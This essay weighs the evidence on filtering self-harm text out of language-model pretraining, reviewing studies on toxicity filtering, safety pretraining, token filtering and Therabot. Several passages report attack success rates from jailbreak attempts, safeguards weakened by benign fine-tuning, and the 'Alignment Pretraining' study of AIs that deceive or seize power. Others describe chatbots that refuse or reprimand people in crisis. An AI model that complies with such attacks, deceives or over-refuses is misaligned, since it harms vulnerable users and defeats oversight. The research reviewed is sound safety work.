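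The opposing view is that getting a method from a chatbot differs from finding one through a search engine. A search engine returns general pages that the person has to choose among, read and apply to their own situation. A chatbot can answer in one message, explain whatever is unclear and fit its answer to what the person has told it. The person may also have spent an hour confiding in it and receiving sympathetic replies, so a method from it could feel like permission. If the person has told nobody about these chats, like most of the young users in McBain, Cantor and colleagues' survey, there may be no one else to object.

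Conversation can also help the person. Google shows a crisis line above the results of many searches about suicide, but it can't ask what has happened or notice that someone's mood is getting worse. Some of the pages it lists may lead to forums where people encourage one another to die. A chatbot that declines to discuss methods and keeps talking could be safer than the search the person would otherwise have made. No study seems to compare the two directly, and it would be very difficult to run one ethically.

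The argument that people could find the information anyway also depends on delay making no difference. Lethal-means counselling, which puts dangerous things out of reach for a while, is based on the idea that delay does matter. Having to leave a conversation and search elsewhere is a much smaller obstacle, and nobody knows whether it has a similar effect, but it could matter to someone who asks on impulse.

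The delay filtering would add depends on the product. In a chatbot with web search, it would add almost none unless the company also controlled what the search could return. It would add the most in an app that runs on an open-weight model and has no search or safeguards of its own. There, filtering might be the only thing that kept the app from giving a user a method immediately.

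## Does a model need to have seen self-harm text to respond well to it?

A model probably needs to have seen some self-harm text, but the evidence comes from experiments on toxic language and medicine, none of which tested conversations with people in crisis. Models that see less toxic text become slightly worse at recognising it and may be harder to train to behave well. By contrast, models that had seen almost no medical text learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an ordinary model did, but they were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another. A chatbot talking to someone in crisis has to make similar distinctions within the subject of self-harm.

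### Filtering out toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. For some models, they scored every document with Perspective, a classifier for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity, and removed those that scored above a cut-off. The strictest cut-off left 61% of the text.

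The most heavily filtered models wrote the least toxic text and were also the worst at recognising it. A model trained with the opposite filter, which removed the documents with the lowest toxicity scores, was the best at recognising toxic language on every test set.

The gap remained even though the researchers fine-tuned each model for 10,000 steps on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text before testing recognition. Having less training text doesn't explain the gap well either, because a quality filter that removed more than half of the text improved recognition.

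The loss may be small in practice. In another experiment, the researchers removed whole sources from a mixed dataset, including two of those with the most toxic text. Removing the books lowered recognition scores by an average of 1.3% and reduced toxic output by 6.2%. Removing a large collection of web pages lowered the scores by an average of 1.5% and reduced toxic output by 5.2%. Someone who cared only about what the model wrote might accept the lower recognition scores.

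Removing a source doesn't always remove its subject. Removing the academic papers slightly improved the models' answers to academic questions, but removing Common Crawl lowered their scores on those questions by 5.9%. The researchers suspect that large, varied sources already cover most subjects. By the same reasoning, dropping a few self-harm forums might make little difference to a model still trained on novels, news and other forums in which people describe despair. A filter that searched every source for self-harm content would remove much more.

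In the same study, a model's scores fell by about 0.4 points on average when its pretraining text was a year older or newer than the test, even after fine-tuning on text from the test's year. That is a small loss for one year, but slang for self-harm changes quickly, and a model that didn't see it in pretraining might not learn all of it afterwards.

However, text can express distress without being toxic. A quiet message from someone who has given up may contain no insult, threat or swear word, so these filters would probably have kept it. The experiment supports the general idea that recognising a kind of language depends partly on having seen it in pretraining. It doesn't show how much distressed text a model needs to read, or whether filtering that text out would cause as small a loss.

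### Adding toxic text, then steering away from it

People rarely use a pretrained model without further training, so what it writes at that stage may matter less than how easily a developer can change it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on toxic text makes the change easier. They trained one-billion-parameter models on the same amount of clean web text and added different amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The posts made up 0% to 25% of each model's training text, in steps of five percentage points.

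The researchers expected toxic text to help because of something they call entanglement. While a model processes text, it represents what it has read as long lists of numbers, which one can picture as arrows in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in that space. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap. The entanglement of concept *i* is its largest overlap with any other concept:

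E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, taken over every other concept j

Here v(i) and v(j) are arrows of length one that point in the directions of the two concepts, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. Entanglement is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, 0.5 if its closest neighbour is 60 degrees away, and 1 if it shares a line with another concept. Pushing a model away from a highly entangled concept also disturbs anything that overlaps with it.

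Li and colleagues first tested this in a tiny model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, which forces at least one pair of features to overlap by 0.43 or more. Features that were rare in the training data had the highest entanglement, which fell towards the level of the others as the researchers added more examples of them. Toxicity is rare in clean web text, so it could also be highly entangled in a real language model, and adding toxic text could reduce that entanglement.

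The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from the internal activity of the full-size models. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan posts than in the model trained with none. A few parts of the 4chan-trained model had become especially good at separating toxic text from other text.

Those parts are useful for steering, a technique that shifts a model's internal activity away from a chosen direction while it writes. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan posts. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and are for the models' responses to prompts from a test called Toxigen. The loss figures are for ordinary web text, so a rise means steering has reduced the model's general language ability.

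| Steering | Clean model: toxicity | Clean model: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The bottom row has the most striking figures, 19.8 against 2.6, but strong steering also made both models much worse at predicting text. The typical probability of the correct next token fell by almost half in the 4chan model and by about a quarter in the clean one. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under weak steering with the clean model under strong steering. The 4chan model was still less toxic, and weak steering lowered that probability by only about 3%.

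The benefit was smaller with more common kinds of post-training. After ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations, the 4chan model scored 37.6 and the clean one 39.3. After preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two replies, the scores were 27.5 and 38.9. The researchers also attacked both models with 200 prompts designed to get harmful answers. With strong steering, these attacks worked on the 4chan model 38.5% of the time and on the clean one 46% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

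The benefit under steering also depended on the amount, peaking at 10% and then shrinking. Li and colleagues describe 25% as deliberately exaggerated and don't recommend it.

Of the five kinds of self-harm text, promotional text is the most like 4chan abuse, because a developer wants the model to recognise it but never write it. The 4chan result is therefore a reason to hesitate before deleting all promotional text. But without steering or prompting, the model trained on the toxic posts was more toxic than the one trained without them, which matters for open-weight models.

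Distress is a harder case because steering pushes a model away from a subject, while a chatbot talking with someone in crisis has to stay with the subject and discuss it well. A clearer internal representation of distress might make it easier for post-training to teach this, but Li and colleagues tested only whether models could be made to produce less of a given kind of content.

### Training on only the safest text

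An experiment in *Safety Pretraining*, which used models of 1.7 billion parameters, has come closest to removing the whole subject of self-harm. Classifiers scored web text from 0 (safe for everyone) to 5 (highly unsafe). Under the scoring instructions, a brief mention of self-harm without detail scores 3, encouragement scores 4, and even a casual mention of a stressful topic scores 1. A model trained only on text that scored 0 should therefore have seen almost nothing about self-harm, including advice on preventing it, and less than usual about everyday unhappiness. It would also have missed a lot of text about crime, violence, sex and politics, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of removing self-harm text.

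The researchers trained the models as assistants, with examples of how to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on harmless data like this is known to weaken safeguards. They then measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests a model complies with. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

| Pretraining text | What it contained | Attack success rate |
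|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Everything, whatever its score | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | Text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | Text with scores of 1 to 3, which a language model had turned into lessons, podcasts and conversations that explain why the subject is sensitive | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | Dialogues based on text with scores of 4 and 5, in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why | 25.1% |
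| Moral education added | Articles that present the ethical point of those dialogues in the style of an educational website | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest text made the model comply with harmful requests more often. It was about as capable as the model trained on raw text, averaging 42.7% on nine standard tests against 42.8%. The researchers think a model that has never seen unsafe patterns can't learn how to respond to them.

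That explanation is plausible, but only the first two rows test it, and they differ by five points. The later models also received many examples of good behaviour. Their lower rates show that teaching a model to handle harmful subjects helps, and it would probably also help a model trained on the raw text. The researchers didn't report adding the same examples to unfiltered text, so it's unclear how much the filtering contributed to the final 20%.

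Straight after safety training, the standard model and the one given the full programme both complied with almost no harmful requests. The difference appeared only after the fine-tuning on mathematics. This makes the result more relevant to apps that other companies build on open-weight models than to a chatbot whose developer tests it after every change.

A model with a low attack success rate can still respond badly to someone in crisis. The instructions for writing the refusal dialogues list subjects such as malware, fraud, harassment and physical harm, but not self-harm. They also require the refusing speaker to explain why the request was inappropriate or harmful. That is a reasonable reply to someone who wants help with fraud, but a person who has just admitted wanting to die could take it as a reprimand.

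### Refusing a subject the model never learned

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered it out of the training data for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared document filtering, which drops every document that a classifier marks as medical, with token filtering, which removes only the medical words and passages. The strictest form of token filtering replaces each removed token with a blank marker.

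With either kind of filter, the models did roughly no better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, though their scores in unrelated subjects held up. When the models with token filtering answered common health questions in their own words, a judge model rated their answers about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. One answer attributed botulism, a kind of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Another answered a question about telling a cold from Covid by discussing low temperatures. The sentences were fluent, so a reader who knew nothing about the subject might not have noticed the errors.

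Next, Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests as usual, then tested them on new examples of both. The models whose medical tokens had been removed refused health questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. This counts against the idea that a model has to know a subject to handle it properly, because the filtered models should then have done worse.

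Other versions of the filter did not work as well. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Training it to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence made this mistake less frequent, so the problem depends partly on the training method. A third version, which could see medical words during training but did not learn to predict them, refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model.

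A model trained on little information about a subject still learned to refuse requests about it. The unfiltered model's low refusal rate doesn't show that a commercial chatbot would struggle to learn to refuse, because these models were small and had only brief refusal training. Large developers train their models much more extensively.

Rathi and Radford offer a way to reconcile this with the experiments on toxic language, which seem to contradict it. A model that has never seen medical text can learn to refuse medical questions by detecting that they are unfamiliar. Toxic language consists mostly of words that also appear in harmless training text, so unfamiliarity is a much weaker clue, and the model has to recognize how the words are being used.

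To check this, the researchers trained probes on the models' internal activity. The probes could separate medical text from other text almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one. The researchers then tested whether probes could tell neurology text from infectious disease text. On this second test, the token-filtered models did substantially worse than the unfiltered model, but the document-filtered models did not. The models in the second test had only 61 million parameters, and larger ones might lose less.

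Leftover medical text could explain why document filtering had such different effects. The researchers found at least one medical token in about 77% of the documents, but the document classifier flagged only 18%, so more than half of all documents stayed in the training text with some medical content. That may have been enough for the models to learn the difference between two branches of medicine, and to make medical questions too familiar for them to refuse reliably.

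Self-harm text probably falls somewhere between medicine and toxic language. After thorough filtering, a word such as "suicidal" would be rare enough to stand out, and a developer could train the model to show a crisis line whenever it appeared. But many people in distress write only that they are tired, that they are a burden, or that they wanted to say goodbye, and these words are common in other settings. A filtered model might therefore catch explicit statements of crisis, which current chatbots handle fairly well, but miss more of the hints that current chatbots already tend to miss. Nobody has tested this prediction, which is based on the medical experiment.

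The experiment also left most text about mental health in the training data. Its filter was meant to remove medical text, and the researchers' definition of medicine excludes psychiatry, mental illness and psychology. The model may therefore still have learned a good deal about sadness, even though it confused botulism with bullying.

### Judging within the subject

A chatbot that refuses to continue whenever someone mentions suicide might never reveal a method and still fail the people who most need a reply.

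To respond well, a chatbot has to tell apart situations that people describe in similar words. Someone with a passing thought of being dead needs a different reply from someone with a plan to kill themselves tonight, and a student who says an exam is killing them is probably not in danger.

Researchers who build suicide risk detectors ask several separate questions about a user's posts. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) has a language model record whether a post expresses credible suicidal intent, whether it mentions a plan, method or time, and whether the language is metaphorical or exaggerated. *RSD-15K* (2025) uses four levels of risk: indicators, suicidal thoughts, suicidal behaviour and an attempt. It gives a detector several of a user's posts in order, because a person's risk can change from one post to the next.

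If someone mentions a passing thought of self-harm, it may be enough for a chatbot to listen, ask a direct question and mention where to find support. If they have a plan, the chatbot should urge them to get immediate help and move away from anything they could use to hurt themselves. Safety planning requires even finer judgement, because the chatbot has to help the person identify the signs that their own crises are beginning.

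Thorough removal of self-harm text could weaken a model's ability to tell a thought of self-harm from a plan, as token filtering weakened models' ability to make distinctions inside medicine. But the analogy is weak, because neurology and infectious disease have technical vocabularies that a model never learns without medical text. The difference between a thought and a plan often lies in ordinary language, such as a verb tense or a mention of tomorrow, and a model can learn how people talk about plans from other text, such as conversations about organising a holiday.

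A model trained without self-harm text is less likely to work out what is specific to suicide. For example, giving away treasured possessions can be a warning sign, but in most other writing it is just a generous act. A model could learn this from a prevention leaflet without reading any forum posts, so developers have a good reason to keep clinical and prevention text even if they remove other kinds of self-harm text.

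### Does mental-health text make detectors better?

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested the value of forum posts directly in *MentalBERT* by continuing the pretraining of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on 13.7 million sentences from Reddit. The posts came from seven communities, most of them about mental health and one for people with suicidal thoughts. The researchers then fine-tuned the original and extended models on labelled posts and compared their F1 scores, which the table gives on a scale from 0 to 100.

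| What the model had to detect | Test examples | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with forum posts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (eRisk) | 619 | 92.3 | 93.4 |
| Depression (CLPsych) | 300 | 66.1 | 69.7 |
| Depression (Reddit posts) | 406 | 95.1 | 94.2 |
| Stress (Reddit posts) | 715 | 80.6 | 81.8 |
| Level of suicide risk (Reddit) | 490 | 60.3 | 58.6 |
| Suicidal thoughts (tweets) | 960 | 88.8 | 89.0 |

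Ji and colleagues conclude that the extra pretraining helps, and scores rose on most of these tasks. But it made very little difference on the suicide tasks. On the tweets, the improvement was equivalent to about two more correct answers out of 960. The model with extra pretraining was slightly worse at classifying levels of suicide risk, the task most like distinguishing a suicidal thought from a plan, though with 490 examples this could easily be chance.

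RoBERTa had already been trained on a lot of web text, so the forum posts may have added little that was new. BERT is a better test. According to Longpre and colleagues, its original training text was about three-quarters Wikipedia and one-quarter books, so it presumably included very few forum posts. Yet training BERT on millions of sentences from the forum posts raised its score on levels of suicide risk only from 58.0 to 58.3.

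This is some of the best evidence that a model can do without first-person accounts of distress in pretraining, at least for sorting posts. All of the models then trained on about 1,000 labelled posts, which seem to have taught them most of what they could learn about this task. But a score near 60 is poor, so it doesn't show that the models without forum posts understood suicide risk well. The models also had roughly 100 million parameters and could only assign labels, which is much simpler than writing a reply.

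The study also included two versions of BERT with extra training on medical text, one on biomedical research and the other on clinical notes. On the eRisk depression test they scored 78.9 and 75.4, well below the original BERT's 88.5. They also did slightly worse than the forum-trained version on suicidal tweets. Text by professionals seems to be a poor substitute for text by the people they treat when the aim is to recognise how those people write. But the medical text was mostly about other subjects, so training on suicide-prevention material might work better.

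Researchers have tried the same approach in other languages. *Chinese MentalBERT* (2024) continued a model's pretraining on about four million items from Chinese social media, using a list of mental-health terms to focus the training on relevant words. A developer who filters several languages could lose more in those where mental-health text is already scarce.

A small amount of later training can improve newer models considerably. In *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning*, Bhat, Dehkharghani and Erdem (2026) fine-tuned an open-weight Llama model with eight billion parameters on about 3,400 Reddit posts. It learned to sort posts into anxiety, bipolar disorder, depression and suicide with an F1 score of 0.76, significantly better than before fine-tuning. But the suicide label came from the forum where a post appeared, and people in a depression forum can be suicidal too.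 Llama had also been pretrained on general web text, so the fine-tuning may have brought out an ability it already had.

Better detection doesn't guarantee a better reply. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) tested a Llama model of the same size on Reddit posts about suicidal thoughts and counted several kinds of failure in its replies. The most common was inattention, which affected 49.2% of replies. Adding only a classification of the post raised this to 67.2%. Adding guidance on how to respond cut it to 0.7%, and adding both cut it to 1.1%. On a set of posts about self-harm, guidance reduced inattention from 33.6% to 0.8%.

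Such a large drop suggests that the model already had most of the ability it needed but wasn't using it. The guidance may also have resembled the criteria for scoring the replies, which would exaggerate the improvement. The argument about filtering depends on whether the same guidance would work on a model that had never read about self-harm. An instruction to acknowledge someone's pain is easy to follow when the person names it, but when they mention only a bad week, the model has to infer the pain first.

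## What can developers do other than delete the text or keep it as it is?

Developers can delete only the most dangerous passages, rewrite harmful pages, mark them with warnings, or add examples of good replies. They can also change the model after pretraining. In the closest experiment, adding good examples worked better than deletion, but that experiment was about how AI systems behave. The nearest evidence on text about distress comes from the history of Therabot, a therapy chatbot.

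### Removing only instructions and encouragement

The narrowest change is to remove information about self-harm methods and text that encourages self-harm, and keep the rest, including posts that express despair or mention a past attempt.

The closest test of this idea is *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which trained small models only on simple sentences about invented drugs and their effects. Some sentences went from a drug to its effect, and others went from an effect to a drug that causes it. The researchers counted a sentence as harmful only if it started from a dangerous effect and named a drug that produces it. In the other direction, the same fact is a warning about side effects, which a patient might need.

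All the models learned to refuse direct requests for harm. The researchers then tried to bypass the refusals and, in a separate test, retrained the models on harmless data. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Training text | After attempts to get round refusals | After harmless retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful sentences rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
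| Every sentence about a dangerous effect removed | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| Harmful sentences removed and safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The narrow filter let dangerous knowledge through because a model that knows which drugs have dangerous effects can work backwards from the effect to the drug. Removing every dangerous effect from the training data prevented this, but it also reduced accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

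Self-harm poses a similar problem. A model that knows what to keep away from someone in crisis already knows part of what a person asking for a method wants to know. But the invented world exaggerates how easily a model can work out harmful answers, because each one is just a known fact reversed. Real instructions usually include details beyond the name of something dangerous, and those are harder for a model to work out.

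### Knowledge that a developer can take out later

Narrow removal also depends on finding the right passages, which current classifiers do only roughly. *Beyond Data Filtering* tests a method that tolerates missed documents. The developer reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted subject and then trains the model in three ways:

- Text labelled as belonging to the subject changes only the reserved part.
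- For some of the text labelled as harmless, the training program switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learns to manage without it.
- All other text trains the whole model as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero. This also removes much of what the model learned from unwanted documents that the labelling missed, because such text tends to change the part that already specialises in its subject. In one test, a small model's training data included 144 million tokens of Spanish stories that the researchers had deliberately left unlabelled. After the reserved part was set to zero, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained with fewer than one million Spanish tokens.

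The researchers also removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Undoing the removal then took 92 million tokens of biology text. Undoing a strict filter that had also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science took just as many, and undoing a technique applied after training took one-seventh as many. The researchers' method needed about 5% or 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

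The method could also produce two models from one training run, with the public getting a version without the reserved part and clinicians using the full one. But the labels apply to whole documents, so if a forum thread contains both a self-harm method and a story of recovery, both would go into the reserved part. The largest model in the study had only 254 million parameters, and text about self-harm has a less distinctive vocabulary than text about biology.

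Planning for removable parts before pretraining also helps. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model that had already learned it. When the researchers used only the masking rule from *Beyond Data Filtering*, the model still scored 68.4% on a test of that knowledge after they removed those parts. Two more techniques reduced the remaining knowledge, but the researchers still needed a separate clean-up step.

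### Rewriting a harmful page

Developers can rewrite the text to try to keep its subject in the training data while removing what makes it dangerous. *Safety Pretraining* used a language model to turn sensitive web pages into lessons and conversations, with instructions to make every sentence safe on its own.

In the paper's example, the original page shows a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a parent explains a sad picture to a child. The excerpt in the paper leaves out the place, the date and the souvenirs, so a model would learn the moral but miss much of the history.

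Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment with self-harm pages, so here is an invented one. Suppose a forum post blames debt for ruining the writer's life, presents suicide as the sensible way out, describes a method, and tells readers in the same position to keep their plans secret. A rewriter following safe-messaging guidelines could:

1. Delete the method, along with any hint that would let a reader guess it.
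2. Stop presenting debt as the only cause, since simple explanations encourage readers with the same problem to identify with the writer.
3. Replace the encouragement with something true and useful, such as the fact that acute risk is often short-lived.
4. Replace the advice about secrecy with advice on talking to someone and getting help.
5. Check that no sentence, read alone, presents suicide as a solution.

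The result might read:

> Serious debt can make people feel trapped, and some of them think about suicide. Debt is rarely the only reason, and the worst of a crisis often passes. If a friend in debt says everyone would be better off without them, you can ask whether they are thinking about suicide, stay with them, and help them contact a crisis line. An adviser can help with the debt once your friend is safe.

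The rewritten version is decent prevention text, but it has lost the writer's reasoning and any slang along with the method. A model that has read only this version may be slower to recognise that reasoning when a user repeats it. The speaker has also changed from a person in despair to an adviser, and a model trained on thousands of such pages might learn to answer despair with generic advice. A developer could reduce these losses by leaving first-person posts unchanged unless they contain instructions for self-harm or encourage it.

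Developers would also need to change the instructions used for *Safety Pretraining* to suit this subject. Under those instructions, the rewriter must preserve essential facts, which on a page about suicide could mean keeping the method and putting a warning beside it. Rewriting may have done so badly in Li, Tang and colleagues' invented world for a similar reason, since the new sentences presumably still linked each dangerous effect to a drug. In *Safety Pretraining*, by contrast, adding rewritten pages made models less likely to comply with harmful requests.

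The main expense of rewriting is running a language model on every flagged page. That project produced more than 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, although rewriting only self-harm content would require far fewer. People who know the safe-messaging guidelines would also have to check samples, because the model can leave in a dangerous detail or make up a reassuring one.

### When to introduce difficult material

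*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* took the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons from *Safety Pretraining* and varied when they were introduced in training. One model trained on them from the start. Two others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of their 600 billion tokens, and a fourth trained only on safe text throughout.

When the models generated text in the ordinary way, those that started at 20% or 60% were the safest right after pretraining, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, the 20% start worked best. But starting from the beginning made the model slightly more likely to answer harmless requests, and it let a simple classifier separate safe from harmful text more cleanly using the model's internal activity.

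Starting later also means training on less of the special text, so the comparison partly mixes the effects of timing and quantity. Sam and colleagues point out that more of this text didn't consistently make a model safer, which suggests timing matters as well. Changing the schedule adds almost nothing to the cost of training once the data exist, and the models' average scores on standard tests differed by less than two percentage points. But none of the tests involved people in distress, so the results don't show when training should first include text about suicide.

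### Teaching a model to check its own writing

A developer can also keep harmful text and label it. *Safety Pretraining* scattered a warning marker through harmful passages, so the model learned to expect the marker near such text. When the model writes a reply, a search program compares several continuations and drops the half most likely to lead to the marker. With this addition, the model complied with about 8% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on mathematics, down from 20%. When researchers introduced the marker only in post-training, the model complied with about 30%.

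Li, Tang and colleagues went further with a method they call safety reflection, which produced the good results in the last row of the table above. A small classifier checks the pretraining text in pieces of up to about 100 words and adds a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each. If the verdict is "unsafe", the classifier also adds the type of danger and then a marker that ends the text. The model learns to add these verdicts to its own writing and to stop after an unsafe one.

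In a test with 1.7-billion-parameter models and real web text, the model trained on reflections in both pretraining and fine-tuning caught about 91% of unsafe replies, compared with about 80% for a model trained on them only in fine-tuning. Its precision was lower, at about 95% compared with 98%, so a slightly larger share of its flags were false alarms. Developers have to run the classifier over the entire pretraining text, although the researchers suggest that treating only the later part might be enough for larger models.

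If the classifier labelled posts about wanting to die as unsafe, the model might learn to stop responding when a user opens up about suicidal thoughts, which is a poor way to treat someone in crisis. The labels would have to distinguish text that endangers its readers from text whose author may be in danger. A label such as "the writer may be at risk" could then lead the model to reply carefully, but nobody seems to have tried this.

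### Adding good examples

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared adding text about AI with removing it. The web contains many stories about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and the researchers suspected that models learn from these stories how an AI is supposed to behave.

The researchers pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a word list to remove most documents about AI, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining text. They trained the other two on ordinary text with about 1% invented documents added, in which an AI system faces a tempting choice. The AI behaves badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The table shows how often each model chose the worse of two actions in a test, before any post-training.

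| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the invented documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removal helped, but good examples helped much more, even in situations the researchers hadn't written about. The advantage remained after both models went through the same post-training. With a standing instruction to behave well, the model trained on good examples then chose the worse action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

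Developers could get most of the benefit without training a new model from scratch. In another comparison of post-trained models, the rate was 15.2% when the good examples were added only in the final 1% of pretraining, and 13.2% when they were included throughout. The models with good examples scored two to four percentage points lower on average on tests of general ability. The test used to measure those rates was also simpler than a conversation with a person in distress, because each question had only two answers, one of them clearly wrong.

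Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. Recovery narratives have a similar shape, because someone considers suicide and finds another way, but they are about the person who needs help. Tice and colleagues changed what a model expects an AI assistant to do, so their results don't show that adding more recovery narratives would make a chatbot better in a crisis. A model could learn from these narratives what has helped people, but not how to reply. Stories in which an assistant or a crisis worker notices an indirect remark, asks about it, and helps the person reach someone would be closer to what Tice and colleagues did.

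### What Therabot learned from three kinds of text

Therabot's developers at Dartmouth College encountered this difference between the person who needs help and the person who gives it. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project, said in an interview for Depresh Mode's *Ep. 209 Nicholas Jacobson* (2025) that the team began in 2019 by training a model on posts from peer-support forums, hoping it would learn to be supportive. When the researchers told it they felt depressed and asked what to do, its replies expressed despair, including a wish for its life to be over.

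The team next trained a model on transcripts of instructional videos for psychotherapists. It replied with "mm-hm" and "go on", and after a few exchanges it attributed the user's problems to their mother, whom the user had not mentioned. Only about one reply in ten was both personal and acceptable.

A New York Times report, reprinted as The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), has the same story in slightly different wording. Both accounts come from the developers, and no outsider seems to have tested the early versions. Jacobson also said he was paraphrasing the exchange because he didn't have the transcript in front of him.

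For the third attempt, experts invented patients and wrote the replies they would want Therabot to give. Another expert reviewed each dialogue before it entered the training data. More than 100 people spent over 100,000 hours on this work. About six months before ChatGPT's release, roughly nine in ten of Therabot's replies met the team's standard. Language models also improved in those years, so the new data may not explain all of the improvement.

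The failures make sense for a system that learns to predict what comes next. On a forum, a post about depression often gets a reply from someone who is also depressed. In a training video, the therapist spends much of the time listening. Neither source contained many examples of the reply the team wanted.

Forum posts may still be useful in pretraining. In Hepburn's *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, Jacobson says that the version in the team's clinical trial was built on Falcon and Llama 2, two openly available general-purpose models. Their training data presumably already included many forum posts. Such posts were bad examples of how the assistant should respond, but they may have helped the model interpret what users said. A developer could therefore keep people's own accounts as background and use expert-written dialogues to teach the model how to answer.

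The review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes the final data as expert-curated transcripts of therapy sessions, but Jacobson is clear that the team wrote the dialogues.

The trial described in Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), users' symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average and those of anxiety by 31%. John Torous, a psychiatrist who was not involved, told the newspaper that a general chatbot, or even a game of Tetris, might have had similar effects. The trial tested only the final version of Therabot, so it can't show how much the choice of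 training text mattered.

### Improving the model and the product after pretraining

Much of Therabot's training data shows how to respond in a crisis. Jacobson told Hepburn that the team decided not to shut down such conversations, because a person willing to talk to Therabot may not be willing to contact anyone else. Separate classifiers distinguish a clear intention to act soon from thoughts of death without intent. When one detects a risk, a red button flashes and directs the user to emergency services or a crisis line. During the trial, the app also paged the research team, who then contacted the participant.

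Staff also monitored every message in the trial. Jacobson says they did this in near real time, but according to the newspaper report, they reviewed Therabot's messages before users saw them. Prior review could have stopped a harmful reply from reaching anyone. According to Dartmouth, the researchers warned that chatbots like this can become dangerous to people in crisis without a clinician's oversight.

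General-purpose chatbots have also improved after pretraining. OpenAI said in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave inadequate replies in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. It attributed part of GPT-5's approach to "safe completions", a training method that teaches a model to help as far as it safely can. The model might give a partial answer when a full one would be dangerous, which suits a crisis better than a flat refusal.

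In October 2025 OpenAI revised GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. In a post on sensitive conversations that month, OpenAI reported that clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the revised model than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. On an automated test, 91% of the revised model's replies met OpenAI's standard, compared with 77% for the August version of GPT-5. Because the two GPT-5 versions came out so close together, the improvement presumably came from post-training. If so, OpenAI cut failures on that test by more than half without changing the pretraining data.

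However, OpenAI designed the test and the standard, and later versions can perform worse. In Stamatis and colleagues' tests, both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 answered high-risk questions directly more often than GPT-5 did.

Companies put different safeguards around their models. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* sorts these safeguards into six types, ranging from crisis-line referrals to therapeutic techniques such as "grounding", in which a distressed person focuses on their immediate surroundings. Most of the prominent companies already use several types.

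These safeguards have their own problems. Risk assessments are poor at predicting who will attempt suicide, and some users would rather talk to an AI than be handed over to a person. Companies also struggle to build AI that validates users' feelings without agreeing with harmful beliefs. Partnership on AI adds that laws in different places may contradict one another or require measures that lack evidence. Changing the pretraining data would do little to solve most of these problems.

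Therabot's staff could phone participants because the trial was small. OpenAI can't do that for everyone who may be in danger. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It also admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is and let through replies they should block.

### How much filtering adds to these safeguards

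For a hosted chatbot, filtering self-harm methods out of the pretraining data can improve only the replies that the other safeguards miss. In Stamatis and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 already gave almost no direct answers to the most dangerous questions. Replies much more often fail to offer support, such as practical steps, and a filter would not help with that.

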